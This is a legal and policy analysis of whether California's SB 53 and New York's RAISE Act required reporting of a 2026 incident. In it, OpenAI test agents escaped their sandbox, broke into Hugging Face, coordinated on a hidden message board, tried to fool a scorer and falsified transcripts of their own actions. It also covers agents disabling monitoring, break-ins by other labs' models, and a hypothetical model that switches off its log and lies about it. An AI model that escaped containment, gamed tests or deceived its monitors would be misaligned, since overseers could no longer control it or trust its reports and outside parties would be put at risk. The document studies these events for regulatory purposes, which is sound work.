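The break-ins probably did not have to be reported, judging by Cal OES's view of the largest one, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody died or was injured, so only the fourth kind of critical safety incident, a model deceiving its own developer, could apply. Evidence that emerged in late August made the breach fit that description much better. But the definition also requires the deception to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it is still doubtful whether it did.

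### What happened, and who disclosed it

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running an in-house test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. It launched tens of thousands of agents built on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. Agents left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a research prototype that the company never intended to release mainly drove the incident. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, reports a total of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

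Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to warn a company that the developer's model has attacked it.

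OpenAI published more details in its technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* adds that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

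If the prototype is a frontier model, being unreleased does not affect the reporting duty. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so if Sol is a frontier model, the prototype probably is too.

### The definition applied to the July evidence

In their July analysis, Arnold and Llerena ruled out the first three kinds of critical safety incident because each requires a kind of harm that the breach did not cause. They then considered the fourth.

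It is unclear whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They bypassed restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information, which might count. But they may simply have used every available means to complete the task, and the public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide what they did. Other evidence from July seems to favour the second reading. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's post-mortem and said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". However, a model that means no harm can still deceive its developer to finish a task.

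The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents defeated a control when they left the test environment, but doing that does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone. Their use of stolen credentials at Hugging Face doesn't show deception of this kind, because any deception there targeted Hugging Face, not OpenAI.

SB 53 exempts an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. Press accounts have read this exemption too broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That evaluation, ExploitGym, tests hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had designed it to produce an attack on a real company. They considered the incident arguably outside the exemption.

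A test from April comes closer to qualifying for the exemption. KQED reports that a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed-off computer system and get a message out. The model did both, then built a route to the wider internet, which was not part of the task. If it had deceived its monitors while escaping, Anthropic could have argued that the test invited the deception. That argument would be weaker for anything the model did after sending the message.

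Arnold and Llerena thought the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and the limited losses at Hugging Face were far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. But the statutory list of routes to catastrophe includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading a developer's control, and the agents had done both on a small scale. The act contains no guidance on whether such small-scale conduct "demonstrates" an increased risk of a very large disaster, which is a matter of judgement.

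Arnold and Llerena also object to the rule's structure. A developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or what the event means for public safety, until someone has investigated. Incident reports are supposed to reveal this information, but the developer needs much of it to decide whether it must file a report.

### Cal OES's answer

Two Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, whether the state's portal had received any reports. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He had already told the committees that the public knew about the incidents through voluntary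 disclosures, not because existing law required companies to report them.

Snow did not explain which threshold he meant. Bauer-Kahan then listed four: computing power, spending, death or injury to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage. SB 53 has no spending threshold, although the vetoed SB 1047 did. Neither mentioned deception in that exchange. The Assembly's briefing paper also omitted it, describing SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Cal OES may therefore have considered only the kinds of incident that depend on harm. If it did consider deception, Snow gave the committees no reasons for rejecting it.

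He was also speaking before much of the evidence was public. John Lindsay of OpenAI had told the same hearing that agents had improvised a way to pass information between test runs, but he did not mention falsified records. Lindsay declined to classify the breach legally while OpenAI was still investigating, and offered to return to the question afterwards.

If OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident no later than 21 July, California's 15-day reporting period had ended by 5 August, five days before the hearing. Snow's answer therefore couldn't have guided OpenAI's original decision. It also doesn't settle the law, because Cal OES receives the reports but the attorney general, who has opened an investigation into the breach, enforces the act, and a court would have the final say.

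Cal OES did respond in other ways. Snow said its cybersecurity centre had briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations, had scheduled more meetings, and was writing procedures for handling serious AI incidents.

### What METR found

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days on its premises and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August.

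OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they looked for a way to cheat. Together they tried to fool the program that scored their work. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how this program worked, not to steal answers.

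Agents also researched how to falsify, edit or delete the transcripts of their own actions. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks as intended. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified some passages, always on a small scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also describes tampering with logs as part of the agents' effort to get their cheating accepted.

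These findings greatly strengthen the case that the first element of the definition was met. In July it was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything. An agent that falsifies the record of its own actions deceives whoever relies on that record, in this case OpenAI. The message board is weaker evidence because an agent can use a forbidden channel, as these did in breaking OpenAI's isolation rules, without making a false statement to its developer.

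OpenAI could still argue that the agents meant to deceive a scorer, which grades a test without controlling or monitoring anyone, but this reading seems too narrow. The agents were trying to evade a supposed check for cheating, which is close to monitoring in the ordinary sense. Staff also use transcripts to find out what agents have done, so false passages can mislead them even if the agents wrote those passages only to affect a grade. According to METR, OpenAI never built the check, but the definition probably covers unsuccessful attempts to subvert monitoring.

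The exemption for evaluations looks harder to invoke too. OpenAI described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A company that says this would struggle to claim that it designed the test to elicit those actions.

The evidence on catastrophic risk is mixed. METR found that agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, and that some joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Both findings suggest a developer could lose control of a large group of agents in a more dangerous setting. But under the statute, the model must use deception "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk. On a strict reading, the small falsifications must demonstrate that risk by themselves, without counting the hack. A broader reading would consider the falsifications and the hack together, because both were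 part of the same effort to cheat the test.

Lindsay told legislators that the test conditions did not represent normal deployment, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards. That is a fair point about the risk to customers, but it is less persuasive under SB 53, which also covers catastrophic risk from a developer's own use of its models.

On the evidence now public, every element is probably present except materially increased catastrophic risk, which a court could decide either way. OpenAI had good grounds for not reporting when it knew only that its agents had broken out and hacked another company, but those grounds weakened once it learned of the falsified transcripts. METR gave OpenAI a first private report before returning to its offices on 5 August, but has not said whether that report mentioned the falsifications. If the 15 days run from when a developer recognises an incident,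 the date OpenAI learned of the falsifications could matter a great deal.

The investigation's figure of 7% is best treated as rough, although its finding that some agents falsified their records is much more reliable. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to analyse the transcripts, and some of the relevant activity was missing from its data. OpenAI excluded earlier incidents and its own response from the investigation, and it could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

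Cal OES gave no sign that METR's report had changed its view. In a statement Mission Local published in September, an agency spokesperson said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but it doesn't explain why an incident in which models falsified records of their own actions falls outside the fourth kind of reportable incident.

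### Break-ins at other companies

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. The organisations had names similar to those of the fictional targets in the test.

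By this account, Claude did not break out of an isolated environment, and nobody has described it as hiding its actions from Anthropic. The false information came from the test's instructions. The three cases therefore do not seem to meet the first element of the fourth kind, which makes them easier to classify than the breach at Hugging Face.

Guru also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If she meant this in the statutory sense, Anthropic had no duty to report that model's conduct, even if it had deceived the company, because the duty covers only frontier models. California's law would only encourage a report.

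Anthropic found these cases by reviewing old logs, which would affect the reporting deadline if any of them had qualified. Both states count from when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, not from when it happened. A developer that finds an eight-month-old critical safety incident in its records therefore still has to report it. An unintended effect is that the reporting period may never begin for a company that never searches its logs.

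Snow told the hearing that Meta's systems had also gained unauthorised access to the production systems of real businesses. Such access is not in itself a critical safety incident, so the legal result would depend on whether a Meta model had deceived Meta. Snow did not name Google. KQED had reported in July that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed no comparable events, and warned that this did not mean none had happened. Meta disclosed its systems' unauthorised access soon afterwards.

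The day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI in September to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour by agents across all the major AI companies. Most of what the public knows comes from companies that chose to disclose incidents or from outsiders they gave access to, so the public cannot tell from the published cases how common such events are.

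### Would New York's law have produced a report?

The RAISE Act was not yet in force in July 2026. It defines a critical safety incident the same way California's law does, and Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois's SB 315 also uses this definition. An event outside California's four kinds of incident would therefore not count in New York either, regardless of the reporting deadline.

If OpenAI had found falsified transcripts while it was still working out how far the deception went, New York's reasonable-belief test might have required a report when California's law arguably did not. But a reasonable belief about the facts doesn't settle what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means. A developer that read those words narrowly could know everything in METR's report and still conclude that it didn't have to report anything.

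If OpenAI had known enough on 21 July to start both reporting periods, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 24 July, 12 days before California's deadline.

OpenAI could also have relied on the act's requirement that a model have some link to New York State. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale to the public, so it was almost certainly covered. The prototype was not on sale, and if OpenAI had built and run it entirely in other states, the act would not have covered its conduct. Whether the act applied to the falsified transcripts would then have depended on which model's agents falsified them.

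A report under either law would have contained little beyond a short description of the event and the reasons it qualified. Arnold and Llerena listed many questions that such a report would leave unanswered, including how OpenAI detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and when it planned to restart testing. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures answered some of these questions, and Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

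### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach because it had several provisions that could have triggered a report. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that the danger of losing control of autonomous AI systems was part of the case for that bill. But Wiener did not say which provisions he meant, and he was defending his own bill while running for Congress. In July he had told KQED that SB 53 was "meaningful and impactful" but that the work was unfinished.

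Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that SB 1047 would have introduced mandatory audits in the state and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. Even if those measures had made a breach less likely, that would not show that this breach met SB 1047's reporting test. Governor Newsom's office responded to the criticism by pointing out that he had signed SB 53, which it said was designed to be updated as threats evolve.

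### Proposals to report without proof of harm

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California on 21 August to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a further request from OpenAI for cybersecurity rules to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

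The word "could" means nobody would have to suffer a loss first, which is an improvement on the harm-based kinds. But the passage calls for monitoring and does not mention reports to the state. If legislators adopted only those words, a developer might have to watch for another Hugging Face breach but have no duty to report it to Cal OES. The definition also requires a threat to a third party's confidential information, so it would exclude a model that deceived its developer without leaving the company's network.

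Arnold and Llerena would go further by basing the reporting duty on whether information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. Unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security could all qualify. They would also require reports of stolen models and loss of control, even when no harm results. The table compares these ideas with current law and includes OpenAI's wording as if it were a trigger for reports.

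| Event | Current law | OpenAI's wording | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face breach | Uncertain | Reportable | Reportable |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable | Reportable |
| An agent falsifies its logs but never leaves the developer's network | Reportable only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Not reportable | Probably reportable, as a safety failure |
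| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |

Developers see many odd results in testing, so a trigger broad enough to cover everything unexpected could overwhelm a small agency with trivial cases. It could also put the companies that look hardest for problems at a disadvantage. To address this, Arnold and Llerena propose requiring only a light report for a wide range of incidents and more demanding disclosures for a narrower group. A company still containing an incident could send a simple notice first and the details later. That seems workable, although the phrase "likely to change the understanding of risk" is too vague to enforce unless an agency can write rules about what it covers.

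According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. These investigations would supply the explanation that an incident report leaves out, but METR proposed them as a practice for companies, not as an amendment to either act.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, had a different objection to OpenAI's plan. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the cost of staff and technology for monitoring could protect established companies from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the safeguards might be needed anyway. His concern applies mainly to continuous monitoring. Filling in a short form after a model has hacked someone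 costs far less, and only companies that train models above the computing threshold would have to do it.

OpenAI's request was also a change of position, though accounts differ on how large. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that OpenAI's letter to Newsom that August did not name the bill, and calls the request a shift of emphasis.

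The request came too late for an easy amendment because California's legislature was in the last days of its session. On 4 September, Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the latter two of whom wrote the New York and Illinois laws, called on AI companies to negotiate a joint pact on the pace of AI development, with independent verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they did not present the pact as a replacement for government action. Their appeal was not a bill, so it would not change what companies must report.

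In November, Ziosi's list of things California needed to do still included getting the government enough information about serious incidents. California's next two-year legislative session begins in December 2026. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two thirds of each house voted to make it take effect sooner. New York could act faster, because DIGIT can add reporting requirements by regulation once the RAISE Act is in force.

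## Can new evidence of misalignment make a published safety claim unlawful?

New evidence does not make an earlier safety claim unlawful if the claim was honest and reasonable when the developer made it. Repeating the claim after the evidence appears is riskier, because the developer then has to justify the claim based on what it knows at that point. General consumer-protection laws also apply and are in some respects stricter than SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

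### The ban and the good-faith defence

Section 22757.12(e) of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, prohibits any frontier developer from publishing or saying anything "materially false or misleading" about how likely its frontier models are to contribute to a catastrophe, or about what it does to control that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. Both bans apply to any statement on these subjects, including one in an interview, a sales presentation or a letter to a legislator.

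A true statement can still mislead. A developer might write in August that its model "never disabled its monitoring in 500 pre-release tests", without mentioning that customers saw it disable its monitoring in July. The act doesn't define "materially", but courts in other fields ask whether a reasonable person would consider the information important. By that standard, leaving out what customers saw in July would probably be material, but misreporting 500 tests as 510 would hardly matter.

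The defence protects a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". A company that sincerely believes its model is safe but never ran an obvious test meets only the first condition. A company that publishes reassuring test results while its own safety team considers the tests worthless would struggle to show good faith.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators added this defence as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns. The defence is reasonable because tests for misalignment are unreliable, and a developer that faced a penalty for every honest mistake would probably publish as little as it could.

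The ban doesn't mention knowledge, so the state need not prove that a developer knew its statement was false. Knowledge still matters to the defence, because good faith depends on what the developer believed, and "the circumstances" include the evidence it had. Most of that evidence is in the company's own messages and test records, which outsiders can rarely see without a subpoena.

New York's rewritten act has the same two bans and the same defence, and it doesn't require knowledge either. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited only "knowingly" false or materially misleading statements, but it also covered omissions. The 2026 amendment therefore made a careless false statement easier to punish and removed the express reference to omissions. Morrison Foerster lists false statements among the violations for which New York's attorney general can seek civil penalties, and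 notes that private parties cannot sue under the act.

### One safety claim over six months

Suppose a large developer releases a model on 1 March 2027. Its system card reads, "We assess the catastrophic risk from misalignment as low, because our monitoring would detect any attempt to evade oversight." On 1 June, university researchers publish a careful study of the model as customers use it. In 30 of 1,000 sessions, the model switched off its activity log and then reported that logging was still running. In its framework, the developer promises a new risk assessment within 60 days of credible evidence against its published conclusions, so the assessment is due by 31 July.

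The study suggests that part of the system card was wrong, but the defence depends on the circumstances in March. If the developer had tested the monitoring thoroughly and found no failures, the statement was probably lawful and still is. The study could still hurt the developer indirectly. If the researchers found the problem in two days with a standard method, the state could ask why the developer had not tried it. An investigation prompted by the study might also turn up a February message in which an engineer reported the same behaviour.

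Now suppose the developer leaves the card on its website after 1 June and says nothing about the study. The hardest question in the example is whether this counts as making a statement. The next part of this section discusses that question.

On 20 June, a salesperson tells a hospital that the monitoring "would detect any attempt to evade oversight". This is a new statement, and the study is now part of the circumstances in which it is made. The same would be true if the developer copied the sentence into the system card for its next model or cited the old card in a blog post as proof of safety. The developer could still have good reason to believe the claim if, for example, it had found that the researchers used an outdated version of the monitoring software. But it would need a reason of this kind, and it would be safer to mention the study and explain why it disagrees.

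On 10 August, the company writes to a legislator that it "continues to comply fully" with its framework, although it has not started the new assessment. This statement falls under the second ban and would be the easiest of the four to challenge. The state would need to prove only that the framework required an assessment by 31 July and that the company had not done one, not that the model was dangerous or that the March card was wrong. The company's best defense would be that it reasonably judged the study not credible, so the 60 days never began. The same letter would probably have been true on 20 June, because the deadline was still weeks away.

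### Does leaving a claim online count as making it?

The developer can rely on the wording of the ban, which forbids it to "make" a statement. In ordinary English, a developer makes a statement once, when it publishes the statement. The system card is also dated and describes an assessment the developer did before release. Both legislatures specified when a developer must publish a new transparency report, and they did not include new evidence about an unchanged model. If leaving the old report online counted as making its statements again every day, the ban would in effect create the duty to update that the legislatures left out.

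The state could answer that customers read the card to decide whether to use the model today. The developer controls the page and could add a sentence about the study in a few minutes. California also requires developers to publish the report "clearly and conspicuously", which suggests that developers are still communicating it to readers. A company that keeps showing buyers a main safety claim it knows is wrong misleads them as much as one that publishes the claim again.

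Securities law has dealt with similar arguments for decades. It protects investors and does not bind a court applying SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but it shows how judges might reason. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to disclose. The Court applied that principle in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). It ruled that a pure omission does not breach the main federal rule against misleading statements to investors, but a half-truth can.

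Some federal appeals courts also recognise a duty to correct. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the Seventh Circuit said a company must correct a factual statement within a reasonable time if it learns the statement was wrong when made. The court refused to require companies to update forecasts that later events proved wrong. The Second Circuit had been more willing to require updates in *In re Time Warner* (1993), which involved statements that later events had made misleading.

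In the example, whether the developer would be correcting the card or updating it depends on when the model began to misbehave. If its weights had not changed since March, it probably had the same tendency then, so the card was wrong from the start and a duty to correct would fit. If the behaviour first appeared after a retraining in May, the card was accurate at first and later became outdated. A state lawyer could ask a court to infer a duty to correct from the ban in SB 53, as courts have done in securities law. The judge would have to decide whether the detailed publication rules elsewhere in the act allow for such a duty.

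In 2008 guidance on company websites, the Securities and Exchange Commission said that a company does not make an old statement again merely because investors can still find it online. It suggested dating older material and keeping it apart from current information so that readers can tell it is historical. New York's highest court took a similar view in a defamation case, *Firth v. State of New York* (2002), where it treated a report on a website as a single publication. The comparison is looser because that rule exists partly to stop the time limit for lawsuits from restarting indefinitely.

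The developer probably doesn't make a new statement by leaving a dated system card online. It would have a weaker case with an undated page headed "How we keep our models safe", which readers would take as a description of its current practices. Deleting the card would be a poor solution, because the act requires the developer to publish it and outsiders would lose the record of what the company had claimed. Adding a dated note that links to the study would be better, although the note would be a new statement and would have to be accurate.

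### When does misalignment bear on catastrophic risk?

The first ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk or its management. If a developer claims that its chatbot gives honest restaurant reviews and researchers find that it invents them, the model is misaligned and the claim is false. But neither act prohibits the claim, because nobody could plausibly connect it to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

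The study in the example is closer to the statutory definition, which includes harm from a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The developer could still argue that switching off a log is far from causing a catastrophe. Its judgement of "low" risk might still hold despite a 3% failure rate in routine programming, especially if other safeguards would stop any serious attack.

The words "management of catastrophic risk" help the state because monitoring is one of the ways the company manages that risk. The system card called the risk low and also claimed that monitoring would detect any attempt to evade oversight. The state could show that the monitoring claim was false without proving that the log failures made a catastrophe more likely, but it would still have to show that the error was material. Materiality should not be difficult to show if the company relied on monitoring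 as its main safeguard.

The ban can therefore apply even when the developer does not have to report the model's conduct as a critical safety incident. A developer must report deception by a model only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, but the ban has no such condition. If a developer had claimed that agents could not falsify the records its safety staff relied on to prevent a catastrophe, the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case could make that claim materially false even if they did not require an incident report.

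How a developer phrases its claim also matters. "We assess the risk as low" is an opinion, while "our monitoring would detect any attempt" is closer to a statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), another securities case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead if it omits facts that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume about its basis. A developer that called the risk low without testing for misalignment might mislead readers in this way.

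### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 involved a promise about misalignment. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although it wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. OpenAI had promised in the framework not to release a high-risk model without first putting safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026). It listed safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities and enforcement against misuse as safeguards.

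Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework also required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had apparently released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken a promise that was now legally binding.

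OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, that the model lacked this autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

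The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove its conclusion, because an earlier, less advanced model already led international tests of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The good-faith defence applies only to statements, not to OpenAI's separate duty to comply with its framework. OpenAI wrote in the system card that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards". This was accurate under OpenAI's reading of the framework but misleading under the Midas Project's. If OpenAI's reading was sincere and reasonable, the defence would protect the statement, but a court that accepted the Midas Project's reading could still find that OpenAI had breached its framework.

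The argument that SB 53 does not bind OpenAI to its Preparedness Framework would be weaker for this release than for later ones, because OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until 28 May. Unless another document served as OpenAI's framework in February, the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate.

Later evidence could weaken the basis for OpenAI's February statements without making them unlawful. If customers showed that GPT-5.3-Codex could work unaided for days, OpenAI could still defend its original conclusion as reasonable given the tests it had. But it would need a new justification to repeat the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy and so did not need the extra safeguards.

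California's Department of Justice would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called a violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plans and change them as needed. His point is weaker if the framework was ambiguous, since the case would then mainly show how much a developer can gain from vague wording.

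### Consumer-protection law in both states

State attorneys general can also challenge safety claims under older laws that apply to all businesses. California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive. The state can also base a claim of an "unlawful" practice on a breach of another statute, so a false statement prohibited by SB 53 could also violate the Unfair Competition Law.

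California's false-advertising law, section 17500 of the same code, covers untrue or misleading statements made to sell goods or services. The company must have known, or been able to find out with reasonable care, that the statement was untrue or misleading. Once a credible study has appeared, a developer would struggle to claim that it could not have known. The law also applies to anyone who "disseminates" a misleading statement. Keeping a page online is easier to describe as disseminating a statement than as making a new one, so the argument about old system cards may be stronger here than under SB 53.

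The developer could object that a system card is a technical document, not an advertisement. But the California Supreme Court took a broad view of commercial speech in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), holding that Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories could fall under both laws because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. A system card describes a product on sale, which helps the state's argument, and the argument would be stronger if sales staff sent the card to buyers.

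New York's General Business Law section 349 prohibits deceptive business practices. In *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 Pension Fund v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995), the state's highest court asked whether the conduct was aimed at consumers and likely to mislead a reasonable one, and did not require an intent to deceive. The court also indicated that a business may be liable for an omission if it alone has information that matters to the consumer. This would fit a developer that hid its own findings of sabotage better than one that ignored a published study, which customers could read themselves.

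Executive Law section 63(12) lets New York's attorney general sue over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. Its definition of fraud includes "concealment" and "suppression", and the state does not have to prove intent. But the attorney general lost a case against ExxonMobil in 2019. The state claimed that the company had told investors it accounted for the future costs of climate regulation in one way while using another internally. The judge found no material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. Likewise, a gap between a developer's internal and published risk estimates would not be enough unless the published version misled people about something important.

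| Law | Conduct it prohibits | Does the developer's knowledge matter? | Only claims about catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Making a materially false or misleading statement | Yes, through the good-faith defence | Yes, except for large developers' claims about following their frameworks |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Not for practices likely to deceive the public | No |
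| California false-advertising law | Making or disseminating untrue or misleading statements to sell something | Yes; the developer knew or should have known | No |
| New York General Business Law section 349 | Deceptive business practices; since February 2026 the attorney general can also challenge unfair and abusive ones | Not for deceptive practices | No |
| New York Executive Law section 63(12) | Repeated or persistent fraud or illegality | Not for fraud as the statute defines it | No |

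These laws give the state several advantages over SB 53. The most important is that the state could bring a consumer-protection case over the invented restaurant reviews, which SB 53 does not cover. But the state may have to show that a claim was likely to mislead the public or consumers, which is harder when only a regulator and a few specialists read the claim.

### California's case against OpenAI

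After the break-in at Hugging Face, attorneys general looked first at these older laws. In a letter of 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They asked the company to preserve its records of the incident, its public statements and any internal complaints about testing safeguards. These records could show what OpenAI knew when it described its testing as safe.

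California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI by early September. He could also draw on binding security commitments that the company signed when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. One was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. At the end of September, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving the company's models.

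The subpoena could reach evidence about OpenAI's own response to the breach, which the METR investigation left out. Calvin told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question. That question would be central if the state had to answer a good-faith defence under SB 53.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law and includes allegedly misleading statements about the safety of OpenAI's development and testing. The second is public nuisance, which concerns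 harm to a community or a considerable number of people and does not depend on what OpenAI said. IBTimes UK's account of the claims does not mention SB 53.

Misalignment is central to the accusation of deception. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI promised safety while developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He also cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. If OpenAI learned this only after making a promise, the finding would be weak evidence that the promise was dishonest when made. But under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can argue that the promise was likely to deceive the public even if OpenAI did not know it was false.

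Much will depend on which statements the court examines. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) says that OpenAI's leaders called building AI "in service of humanity" the company's first commitment. That statement is too general to prove false. A claim that dangerous tests take place in an isolated environment with working monitors is specific enough for the state to check against OpenAI's logs.

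Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK explains that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number alone does not show that OpenAI lied, since a company can disclose many failures and still describe its precautions accurately. To prove deception, the state would have to compare the incidents with OpenAI's public statements at the time.

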